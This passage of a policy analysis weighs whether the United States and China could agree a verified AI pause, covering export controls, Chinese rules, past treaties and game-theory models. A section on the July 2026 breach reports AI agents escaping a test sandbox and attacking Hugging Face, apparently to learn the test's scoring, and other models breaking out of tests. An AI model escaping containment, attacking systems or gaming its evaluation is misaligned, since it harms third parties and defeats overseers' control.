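The organisers choose the guests at these meetings, so the statements cannot show what the average AI researcher in either country thinks. Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher who attended the Beijing meeting, found "remarkable agreement" there on safety and red lines, according to Silicon UK, but that agreement is less surprising if most of the guests were already worried. Bengio and Russell have campaigned on the dangers of AI for years, and a scientist who thought those dangers exaggerated would have little reason to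 accept an invitation or sign the resulting statement.

The objection is weaker for China than it looks. Zheng, who gave the warning, was not a signatory. The Chinese signatories also include company executives and a former diplomat, who had more to lose than an academic from signing something their government disliked. If prominent Chinese experts do avoid contradicting the party, their signatures are some evidence that Beijing tolerates talk of registration, safety cases and delayed releases, though that is much less than supporting the policies. American professors can sign whatever they like, so their signatures are not evidence of Washington's position.

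The second objection, that the participants cannot bind their states, is true, but defenders of the dialogues point to the Pugwash conferences, whose scientists could not bind their states either. In 1955 Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell appealed to scientists from both sides of the Cold War to warn of the nuclear danger together. About thirty people attended the first conference, in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, in 1957. Gardels credits the conferences with influencing the Partial Test Ban Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the conventions on chemical and biological weapons. In the defenders' view, unofficial talks prepare definitions, methods and personal contacts that governments use once they want an agreement.

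Gardels's magazine belongs to the Berggruen Institute, which hosted the Venice meeting, so he is not a neutral judge. He also calls the scientists "disinterested", though some signatories run AI companies. His history is still a fair reply to the claim that talks without authority are useless, but it does not show that such talks make governments want an agreement. The first treaty on his list dates from 1963, six years after the first conference and less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, which had given both governments a strong motive. There may not be six years to prepare an agreement on AI. Xiao adds that American and Chinese researchers now have fewer chances to meet, and that they need to be able to do so without endangering their future travel or risking trouble for their employers.

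If a crisis gave the two governments a motive, some of the scientists' work would be closer to usable than the rest. The red line on power-seeking would need a definition before anyone could negotiate over it. For cyberattacks, the London signatories have already proposed a trigger, a consequence and a legal form, but left officials to decide how capable a model must be before the rule applies.

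## How each state has behaved

Both governments made real sacrifices over AI in 2026, but mainly to protect their position against each other. Washington gave up chip sales to keep compute from Chinese developers, and Beijing denied its own laboratories a large stock of American chips to help Chinese chipmakers grow. Neither government is known to have stopped frontier training at home on safety grounds. Two American companies stopped some of their own training after their systems broke into other organisations' computers.

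### American controls on chips and models

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. It relaxed the restrictions in December 2025, when Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions the Commerce Department attached in January. Shipments to China could not exceed half of what American customers received, independent testers in the United States had to check the chips, and eligible chips carried a 25% tariff. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls, said the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Washington was selling compute for money and market position; it asked for no restraint in return, and none of its conditions concerned what Chinese developers could train.

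On 16 November 2026 the United States tightened its chip export controls, aiming at the data centres outside China that Chinese developers rely on for frontier training. Earlier controls covered shipping chips but not using them remotely. Exporters now need a licence for chips going to any data centre in the world that gives companies based in China access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). An H200 is rated at about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 of them, far fewer than a frontier developer needs. The rule also covers chips already in place if their owner later rents them to Chinese customers, and it adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It is not a complete ban, because officials will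 consider applications case by case, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026).

The rule came out as Trump set off to meet Xi and was due to take effect on 19 November, the day they met. It may have been a bargaining move, since Trump often threatens or takes action on technology before such meetings. But *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) points out that the Commerce Department was also under pressure at home after reports that it had ignored chip smuggling.

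The rule may cost the United States little. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) cites a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that the rule could reduce Nvidia's data centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the following year. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, replied that other customers were waiting for the chips and that total revenue would not suffer.

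Washington has also restricted models directly. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched them off for everyone. Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026) calls this the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced AI. According to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*, Anthropic believed officials had learned of a way to bypass a safeguard meant to stop the models from finding software vulnerabilities. The company objected that a narrow flaw did not justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users. Even an administration that opposes AI regulation can force a frontier model offline within a day. However, the order was meant to keep the models from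 foreigners, and it left Anthropic free to train new ones.

The dispute over distillation has added to the distrust. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. American security agencies issued their own advisory in September. If the agencies are right, Chinese developers owe part of their progress to American releases, and halting those releases would slow them too. That would weaken Bessent's argument that the United States cannot pause because China would not.

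### Beijing's refusal of American chips

Bessent said on 20 November that there had been "a paucity of orders from the Chinese on the H200s", The Straits Times reported. This is misleading, because Chinese companies wanted the chips and their government kept most of them out. Washington had approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) found in July that more companies had licences but deliveries were still negligible. In August Beijing began to admit limited numbers of the chips for ByteDance and Tencent. Each company had American permission to buy up to 100,000, but most had to stay outside mainland China, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

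By November about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to a Reuters report cited in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Several large internet companies had obtained only about 10,000 each. On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping the chips to China. It had sold $2.4 billion worth of H200s and related products there in the previous quarter. Kress did not give a reason for the halt, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

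The 600,000 figure may be too high. If Nvidia sold all those chips in that quarter, $2.4 billion would be only $4,000 per chip, a small fraction of what an H200 costs. But if the figure is right, Beijing was refusing a lot of compute. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so the stock in Hong Kong would nearly match Epoch AI's middle estimate of all the compute smuggled into China through 2025.

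Chinese chips are a poor substitute for now. Graylin and colleagues report that practitioners at the Shanghai conference described Huawei's chips as roughly two generations behind the leading foreign ones, and that developers have to spend engineering time adapting their models to Huawei's chips. In the same collection, Kristy Loke, who studies China's AI governance, traces the drive for self-sufficiency to American sanctions on the telecoms company ZTE in 2018. Within weeks of the sanctions, Xi told leading scientists that core technologies could not be "obtained, bought, or begged for".

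Beijing probably gave up more by keeping the H200s out than either government did through any other AI decision in 2026, and it did so for independence rather than safety. The decision still matters for mutual restraint because it shows that Beijing can make its companies go without compute they want. It also suggests that Chinese leaders do not expect the next year of the race to settle everything, since they would otherwise have been unlikely to leave the chips in Hong Kong. The sacrifice was smaller than it looks, though, as long as Chinese companies could use such chips abroad. The American rule of November threatens that access.

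### Chinese rules on models

China's binding AI rules have mostly concerned content. But a policy on AI agents issued in May 2026 names "operational loss of control" as a risk and requires developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Officials have also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which would be the world's first, according to Brian Tse of Concordia AI. These measures cover how agents behave and what happens when they go wrong, but do not limit their capabilities.

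A limit on capability would also need someone with the power to enforce it. Paul Triolo, writing with Graylin, found little public evidence that even Shanghai AI Laboratory, perhaps China's most capable evaluator, can legally require a company such as Alibaba or DeepSeek to give it access to an unreleased model.

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries published draft rules that set numerical thresholds for frontier models, but only for exports. Under the draft, which ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) analyses, a developer would need a licence to export the core technology of a model that took at least 10²⁶ FLOP to train, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's top ten on measures such as performance or usage. As of 20 October, no released Chinese model was thought to have reached the compute threshold. The most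 any had used was about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but four models, including Kimi K3, were above the parameter threshold.

Under the draft, companies could still train models of any size, and foreigners could still use them over the internet. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) confirms that such use is exempt. Publishing the weights of a covered model would require a licence, but the government would grant it automatically. Alibaba had announced in September that it planned models with five to ten trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), and the draft would not stop it from building them.

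The commerce ministry gave safety as a reason for the draft. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* quotes the ministry's concern that criminals or other non-state actors might acquire AI that writes and modifies malicious code. That may well explain the controls on hacking tools, but it is a less convincing reason for the controls on large models, because a government trying to keep powerful models from criminals would restrict open release first. ChinaTalk instead places these controls among those that mainly protect Chinese intellectual property.

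The draft also required companies to register relevant exports immediately, before the rules were final. By 22 October DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). A register of large models could later help Beijing enforce a limit at home. The compute threshold matches one in California law and in a 2023 American executive order, which would give negotiators a familiar number to start from.

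### What changed after the July breach

From 11 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents that had escaped from a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI established only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. In an investigation published on 26 August, METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI agents, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them had joined the attack, apparently mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked.

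On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests since April, Anadolu Agency reported. In August Moonshot's Kimi K3 bypassed a sandbox, a sealed environment for testing software, at AISI in Britain. The summer works as a rough natural experiment because both countries received a public warning about loss of control, and no agreement governed how either responded.

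The laboratories responded with pauses. The dates and terms below come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), and reports by Reuters, Axios and the Press Trust of India. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks.

| Date in 2026 | Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI | Internal work on its Astra model that did not meet stricter controls | Not stated |
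| Announced 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned run of frontier reinforcement learning | Until 28 August |
| Announced 31 August | Anthropic | External cyber tests, and riskier reinforcement learning | Several weeks for the training |
| By 25 September | OpenAI | Other training, testing and running of its most capable models with tools | Until it is confident in added safeguards |
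| Reported 28 September | OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date |

These pauses delayed the companies' work and may have reduced their income, so they are better evidence of concern than a signature on an open letter. But they were partial. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, between two of its pauses and two days after classing it as the company's first model with "Critical" cyber capabilities. Meta delayed a model over safety and security concerns, but its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that the industry did not need to slow down. Other competitors carried on, with Elon Musk's xAI releasing Grok 4.6 on 12 August and Google announcing Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September.

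The pauses show that a laboratory can stop quickly once it is alarmed. They give less evidence about whether it would join a longer pause with its rivals, because each company was repairing its own security and could restart when it chose.

No Chinese laboratory is known to have done the same. DeepSeek released an experimental model on 21 August, according to Bloomberg, and the electronics company Xiaomi published the weights of new models in September. Moonshot did not announce a pause after Kimi K3 bypassed the British sandbox. A Chinese company might have stopped work without saying so.

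The American government's main response was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on 29 September with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. The accord has no legal force and does not limit training, though Trump called it "morally binding". On 9 September, OpenAI had called for mandatory national rules. In October, Trump appointed Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force".

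The Chinese government issued warnings and worked on rules. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at the cyberspace regulator, called for vigilance about models that escape sandboxes and attack real systems, a scenario that closely resembles the July breach. Version 3.0 of the safety framework appeared that month, and the draft export controls followed in October. The breach cannot have caused all of this, because the agent policy dates from May and the press reported in July that Beijing was already considering export controls.

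Chinese state media used the breach to argue for openness. Hugging Face had analysed the attack with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, because leading American models could not distinguish a defender from an attacker and refused to help (*Chinese AI model used to stop rogue OpenAI agent*, China Economic Review, 2026, summarising a Reuters report). *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent* (Chen, Tao and Chen, 2026) quotes Chinese experts who took this as proof that openness and cooperation protect people better than blocking technology. The American laboratory's failure thus strengthened Beijing's case for open-weight models, which are harder to control than closed ones.

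Apart from agreeing on an incident channel in September, the two governments responded separately, and neither limited what its developers could train. This makes an early pause seem less likely, since a much clearer warning short of a disaster is hard to imagine. It is weaker evidence about a late pause, because the breach is not known to have killed anyone and officials could reasonably believe that better security would prevent another one.

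### Records on earlier promises

The closest precedent between the two countries is a promise Barack Obama and Xi made in September 2015 that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for the benefit of its companies. The American security company FireEye found in *Red Line Drawn* (2016) that intrusions by groups based in China had fallen sharply, but that the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise. American charges against five Chinese military officers in May 2014, the threat of sanctions and a reorganisation of China's armed forces may explain much of the decline.

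By late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement. That December the Justice Department charged two Chinese men with a long hacking campaign and linked them to China's Ministry of State Security. China denied the accusations. The dispute was hard to settle because the agreement banned only hacking meant to help a competitor, and both countries could still spy for national security. An investigator had to establish the hackers' motive as well as their identity. A cap on training compute would avoid the problem of motive, because whether a training run exceeds the limit doesn't depend on what the developer intended.

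In July 2024 China suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. The two sides had held only one round, in November 2023. China broke no promise, but it showed that it would use security talks to apply pressure in an unrelated dispute, and it could do the same with AI talks. Some nuclear diplomacy continued despite the suspension, and four months later Biden and Xi reached their understanding in Lima.

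The United States has more often left agreements openly. During his first term, Trump withdrew from three:

- **The Iran nuclear deal, in May 2018.** International inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its limits. China was a party to the deal.
- **The INF Treaty, in August 2019.** This was the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Washington accused Russia of deploying a banned missile, and its NATO allies agreed. American officials also complained that the treaty did not bind China.
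- **The Open Skies Treaty, in November 2020.** It let members fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory. Washington said that Russia had restricted some flights.

The American withdrawal from the Iran nuclear deal is the most damaging precedent for a pause, because the United States left while inspectors were confirming Iran's compliance. China could reasonably conclude that passing inspections would not keep the United States in an agreement. The people Graylin met in Shanghai were willing to cooperate on AI but doubted that the United States would honour what it signed. American chip policy will not have reassured them. The Biden administration issued worldwide chip controls in January 2025, the Trump administration announced four months later that it would not enforce them, and a different set of worldwide controls replaced them in November 2026.

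The United States gave the required six months' notice before leaving the INF and Open Skies treaties. A similar clause in an AI agreement would give China some warning, but the United States would still lead in models and compute when it resumed development. The United States has more reason to worry about a hidden breach, and China about an open withdrawal, so inspections that satisfied the United States might do little for China.

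### Leverage or containment

Supporters of the export controls can argue that the controls give Washington something valuable to trade. Graylin found that the controls and American blacklists had replaced tariffs as China's main grievance. The controls also allow time for the kind of slowdown Amodei wants. Projections in Congress suggest that China will not make a chip equal to the H200 until 2028.

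The United States can use its chip export controls as leverage only if it is willing to relax them, and it has never publicly offered to do so in return for limits on AI. It allowed H200 sales for commercial reasons, then tightened the rules on remote access to close a gap. China has refused the H200, which makes older chips less valuable as a concession. Remote access to the newest chips would be worth more, because Chinese developers still rely on it.

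The Treasury's role would make such an offer easier to arrange. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule, according to BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. The Treasury, Bessent's department, would therefore be offering the concession, and it already takes part in the AI talks.

The rival view is that the controls have convinced Beijing that any American proposal for restraint is meant to hold China back. China Daily called the September appeals by Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Several people told Graylin that if Washington really cared about safety, it would let Chinese laboratories have more compute, since laboratories short of it cut corners on testing. They had an obvious interest in saying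 so, and a laboratory could also spend the extra chips on a larger model. But the controls make their suspicion of Washington's motives easy to believe. China's commerce ministry promised unspecified countermeasures to the November rule.

American chip controls have not prevented agreements that require little of either country, so the containment view can be taken too far. China agreed to the incident channel while strict controls were in force. Three days after Washington tightened them, Xi met Trump and still asked for coordination on AI safety. The controls are much more likely to obstruct a cap or a pause, which could lock in a hardware gap that American policy helped to create.

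The controls currently serve more to contain China than to give Washington leverage, because Washington has not tied them to anything China could do about AI risk. A single offer could change that, but it will be worth less as Chinese chips improve. The November rule may also make a limit on compute easier to enforce. To satisfy exporters, data centres abroad will have to record who their customers are and who owns those customers, and inspectors would need much the same information.

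### What conduct cannot reveal

Neither state has publicly offered the other a verified pause, so neither has had to accept or refuse one. Smaller offers would also be informative. For example, Washington could propose to license some remote access in return for shared test results, or Beijing could delay an open-weight release while foreign testers examined the model. Neither state is known to have made such an offer.

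Some restraint may also be invisible. The American system for reviewing models before release is secret, and when officials restricted Anthropic's models in June, they did not tell the company the details of their concern. According to press reports that Graylin cites, Chinese officials had met technology companies to discuss restricting foreign access to models that were not yet public. If Beijing has ever told a laboratory to withhold a model for safety reasons, Washington may not know.

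## What models of an AI race predict about joining and keeping a pause

Researchers have used game theory to work out how a self-interested government would respond to an offer of a verified pause. The government may refuse to join because it expects to gain more by racing, or it may join and then cheat. With plausible payoffs, an early pause tends to fail because governments refuse to join, and a late one because they cheat. But nobody can measure those payoffs, and fairly small changes in what governments believe can reverse the pattern.

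### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate by pausing or defect by racing. Both prefer a joint pause to a joint race, but each would do best by racing while the other pauses. Racing is also better than pausing if the other races, so both race and end up worse off than if both had paused. In a stag hunt, each player prefers a joint pause even to racing alone. The name comes from hunters who can catch a stag only together and who settle for a hare if they doubt one another. Each player will do what it expects the rival to do, so either a joint pause or a joint race can last.

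In a prisoner's dilemma, unlike a stag hunt, racing alone is better than a joint pause. Beliefs about risk can determine which game governments are in. Governments that think frontier AI is fairly safe expect to gain a lot by racing alone. If they come to believe that a lone winner would run a serious risk of destroying itself, they expect to gain less, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. To pause, each government then needs only enough confidence that the other will pause too.

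Researchers disagree about which game describes AI. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for language models, classifies capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence (AI that far surpasses humans) is a stag hunt, which it calls a trust dilemma. The paper starts from two assumptions made by people who want the United States to race: that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed and put their survival first.

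Katzke and Futerman then argue that these assumptions are reasons not to race. A nuclear-armed rival that expected such an advantage would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. A system able to defeat a great power's armed forces would also threaten its own makers if they lost control of it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge could overpower the country's democratic institutions. In the paper's illustrative payoffs, joint restraint is worth 10 to each state and a joint race is worth 1. A state that races alone gets 2 and the other gets 0, so neither would want to race alone.

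The weak point is the value of 2 assigned to racing alone, because a leader who thinks the race decisive, as Trump does, would set it far higher. Katzke and Futerman themselves describe a case in which a rational government races despite the danger. In their example, Washington believes its own project has a 10% chance of ending in a loss of control that threatens human survival. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers equally bad, so it races. By the same reasoning, an agreement that reduced the chance of a Chinese breakthrough below 10% would make holding back the better choice.

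*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic about voluntary pauses. It describes a "suicide region" in which states race even though they expect to end up worse off, because coming second would be worse still. It argues that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work there because they do not change the payoffs. This is a good objection to a promise without verification, but inspections change the payoffs because a cheater may get caught.

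### Races in which nobody can stop

The best-known model of an AI race, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), does not include a pause. In the model, several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a given capability and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI works instead of causing a disaster. Each team values its own safe win at 1 and a disaster at 0. How much it values a rival's safe win depends on the enmity between teams, and at full enmity a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

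Greater enmity makes teams less careful, and more competitors usually do too. Surprisingly, knowing more about capabilities can also raise the risk of disaster, because a team that finds its rival close behind has the most to gain from taking fewer precautions. For two teams at full enmity, whose capabilities can vary over twice the range of their safety choices, the formulas give no chance of disaster if neither team knows any capabilities, even its own. The chance rises to 33% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if each knows both.

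In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) extended this model to two states and added luck. They call a race decisive if a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely. In their formula, a lead of half a point wins 62% of the time when decisiveness is 1 and more than 99% when it is 10. More decisive races are usually more dangerous. When capabilities are public knowledge, states with very different capabilities compete less, but states with similar capabilities drastically reduce safety. On balance, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive.

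Openness about capabilities should be safer early in a race, when the race is probably less decisive. Late in the race, it could show the follower that it is close enough to win by taking risks. This is a reason for caution about exchanging test results without also agreeing on limits. It is a weaker argument against sharing information as part of a pause, because states in these models can choose only how carefully to race, not whether to race. Under a pause, information also helps each side catch the other cheating.

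### Models that allow a pause

In the simplest of the 2026 models, two states each choose once between pausing and racing. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, assume that racing adds speed but carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. They set the value of a safe win at 1 and ask how large the loss from a catastrophe must be before pausing is the better choice.

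For evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race with little technological uncertainty, the model gives two thresholds for the harm from a catastrophe, measured against the value of winning. If the harm is less than about 1.6 times that value, both states race. If it is more than about 8.9 times, each state pauses even if the other does not. Between those figures the states face a stag hunt, in which each prefers to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. Doubling the technological uncertainty, or reducing the winner's advantage by 30%, lowers the first threshold to about 0.8.

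A large lead can make a pause less stable. If the leader has a 90% chance of winning and the cost is between about 1.0 and 3.7, the leader would pause even alone, and the follower would race to overtake it. Roussel and colleagues call this "subversion".

The loss from human extinction would surely be more than nine times what a state could gain by winning, so on these figures both countries should already have stopped. They have not, which suggests that officials do not accept the premises. In the formulas, a state can gain speed only by taking risks, but an official who thinks AI is fairly safe would expect to gain speed at little risk. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see the danger, citing open letters, polls and safety summits, mostly from 2023 to 2025. American officials' statements in 2026 suggest otherwise. Two of the researchers are affiliated with the Future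 of Life Institute, which organised the Statement on Superintelligence.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two AI companies that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances steadily, and once the more capable company gets ahead of that research, a disaster that would end both companies' profits becomes possible. If the risk of disaster is low, only racing is stable. If it is high, pacing is stable and an all-out race is not. At intermediate risk, either racing or pacing can be stable, as in a stag hunt.

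One of Fudenberg and Koh's examples shows why a company in the middle range would not slow down first. A slight leader gets a payoff of 0.3448 by racing at once and 0.3396 by slowing down until a rival that never stops racing catches up. Both companies would do better by pacing together, but neither can make that happen alone. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that their results might also apply to the United States and China. But governments care about more than profit, and a government that counted the public's losses in a disaster would find pacing easier to accept.

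### An illustrative example: who joins

The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose each country values winning the race at 10, losing it at −5, a catastrophe at −100, and a pause that holds at 1. Let p be the chance that racing ends in catastrophe.

A leader with a 70% chance of winning expects 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5 = 5.5 from racing if there is no catastrophe. If the probability of catastrophe is p, racing is worth 5.5(1 − p) − 100p, so the leader prefers the pause only if p exceeds about 4.3%. If the leader's officials put p at 2%, they expect 3.4 from racing and refuse to join. A follower with a 30% chance of winning expects −0.5 from racing even if there is no catastrophe, so it joins at any p.

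The follower is harder to persuade if the pause locks in its inferior position. If the follower values such a pause at −2, it joins only when p exceeds about 1.5%. The leader could make the pause more attractive by offering something in return. *The IAEA Solution* describes such a pact, in which the country that is behind gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries. The pact is self-enforcing because each side gains more by keeping it than by breaking it.

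These thresholds assume that each country expects the other to keep the pause. If a country racing alone would win 95% of the time and p is 5%, the leader would join a pause it trusted completely, but not if it saw more than about an 8% chance that the follower would cheat undetected. If p is 10%, the leader would accept up to about a 41% chance of undetected cheating. Even slight distrust can therefore prevent an agreement when governments see only a modest danger.

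### An illustrative example: who keeps the promise

With the same payoffs, if everyone agrees on the risk of catastrophe, p, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt as p rises. A country that races alone and wins 95% of the time expects 9.25 if there is no catastrophe, which makes racing alone better than the pause when p is below about 7.6%. Below 4.3%, the leader will not join the pause. Between 4.3% and 7.6%, both countries want the pause but each is tempted to cheat, which is a prisoner's dilemma. Above 7.6%, the game is a stag hunt, and neither country wants to race alone.

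If p is 10%, the pause should therefore need little policing. But the managers of a secret project may believe that their work is safer than an open race. If they estimate only a 3% risk and a 95% chance of winning, undetected cheating is worth 9.25 × 0.97 − 3, or about 5.97, to their country. If the other country detects the project, the open race restarts at 10% risk, which is worth −5.05 to the leader and −10.45 to the follower.

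The leader complies if 5.97(1 − d) − 5.05d is no more than 1, where d is the chance of detection. This requires d to be at least 45%. The follower, which has more to lose from an open race, complies if d is at least about 30%.

| Country | Joins if p exceeds | Value of a restarted race | Complies if detection is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 4.3% | −5.05 | 45% |
| Follower | Joins at any p | −10.45 | 30% |
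| Follower that values the pause at −2 | 1.5% | −10.45 | 49% |

A pause that holds the follower behind the leader is therefore harder both to join and to keep. The pause would need less inspection if concessions made it more valuable to the follower.

With the same payoffs, a pause is much easier to keep early in the race. Suppose p is 5% and a few months of cheating early on would raise the leader's chance of winning only from 70% to 75%. Cheating would be worth 0.94, slightly less than the pause, so the leader would comply even if nobody was watching. Late in the race, the same few months might raise its chance to 95%, making cheating more valuable.

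Detection deters cheating only if the other country would restart the race in response. In the example, the leader nearly always would, since it has a good chance of winning. The follower might not. If it too believed that the leader's secret project carried only a 3% risk, it would expect −7.1 from staying paused and −10.45 from an open race, so it would stay paused. It would restart only if it put the risk of the leader's project above about 6.5%. China, as the follower, might therefore catch the United States cheating and have no good way to respond.

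### Why time works against a pause

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) is the most detailed of the 2026 models and is about how long a country has to respond. Gan separates joining from keeping in much the same way. With a different set of illustrative payoffs, Gan finds that a 32% chance of timely detection is enough to deter cheating. That is close to the follower's figure above, but both sets of payoffs are invented, so the similarity is not evidence that 30% would be enough in practice. Deterrence does not require near-certain detection in either model, though at Gan's threshold a country that cheated anyway would still escape timely detection about 68% of the time.

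During a pause, AI systems stop improving but the number of chips keeps growing. A secret project that starts later has more compute, so it reaches the leader's frozen level sooner. In Gan's main example, the follower begins six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a paused leader. If it started cheating a year into the pause, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7. Inspectors would therefore have to detect cheating faster as the pause goes on, which costs more, and neither country will spend more on monitoring than it gains from the pause. In this example, the pause stops being worth its cost after about 19 months. If monitoring costs half as much, the pause lasts nearly 32 months, and if monitoring costs twice as much, the pause never starts.

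Gan's main example resembles the situation in 2026, with the follower about half a year behind and short of compute. Closer rivals would have less time. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and the pause could not start at the monitoring cost used in the main example. This gives Washington an argument for keeping its hardware lead during a pause, although Beijing sees that lead as the problem.

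In the same model, halving the rate at which the follower learns from the leader adds 2.9 months to its catch-up time. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, a rough stand-in for chip controls, adds 1.3 months. Gan does not estimate what either measure would cost, but the comparison suggests that better protection against distillation and theft might do more for a pause than tighter chip controls.

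If both countries did the same amount of safety research and could verify it, the pause in Gan's example would last about 25 months instead of 19, because it would be safer and therefore worth more to each of them.

Greater danger does not always make a promise to pause easier to keep. In one version of Gan's model, a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. A leader that caught the follower cheating would rather stay paused than risk a renewed race it would probably not survive. The follower would know this, so it would not believe a threat to restart until after about six months of safety research.

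Fudenberg and Koh reach a related result by assuming that a company's progress stays hidden for a fixed time. A longer delay lets a cheater build a larger lead before its rival can react. At moderate risk, the companies keep pacing only if the delay is short enough, but at high risk they keep pacing however long it is, because neither wants to get ahead of safety research even in secret. Fudenberg and Koh recommend placing outside evaluators inside the companies to shorten the delay. For two governments, the equivalent would be inspectors with access to unreleased models.

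### Deterrence by sabotage

A country that caught its rival cheating could also attack the secret project. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state made an aggressive bid to dominate AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, by covert cyberattack or, at the extreme, by striking its data centres. Hendrycks et al. consider such sabotage relatively easy and claim that MAIM already describes the AI superpowers' position.

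This kind of deterrence does not require a treaty. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes an escalation ladder that runs from cyberattacks and model poisoning to destroying data centres or chip supply chains. The threat alone might persuade states to police themselves and avoid provocative projects. If so, it would produce something like a pause without either government joining one.

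In the illustrative example, however, mild sabotage is a weaker deterrent than a restarted race. If a cheater that is caught only loses its project, for a payoff of 0, deterring it requires at least an 83% chance of detection. If sabotage might lead to war, lowering the payoff to −20, a 19% chance is enough. The threat therefore deters best when it is most dangerous to carry out. That danger might make a government hesitate to bomb a data centre in a nuclear-armed country, and its rival might count on that hesitation.

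Katzke and Futerman, writing before the proposal appeared, treated the same possibility as a reason not to race. They thought a country falling behind might gamble on a limited attack, hoping that nuclear-armed opponents would keep the war small. An attacker could also mistake ordinary development for a bid for dominance, since a large training run looks much the same in either case. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. Threats against data centres would be unlikely to reduce that risk. The paper also refers readers to *Refining MAIM*, a reply by David Abecassis of MIRI. The reply's subtitle mentions "changes required to meet conditions for deterrence", which implies that the proposal does not meet them yet.

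The claim that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) already exists is hard to reconcile with the events of 2026. Developers in both countries continued to build more capable models, so the threat of sabotage, if either government felt it, did not stop them. The threat might matter more once either country seemed close to a decisive advantage. Sabotage could then support a late pause as a last resort, but it would depend on detection and give each country a reason to hide and harden its data centres, which would make inspection more difficult.

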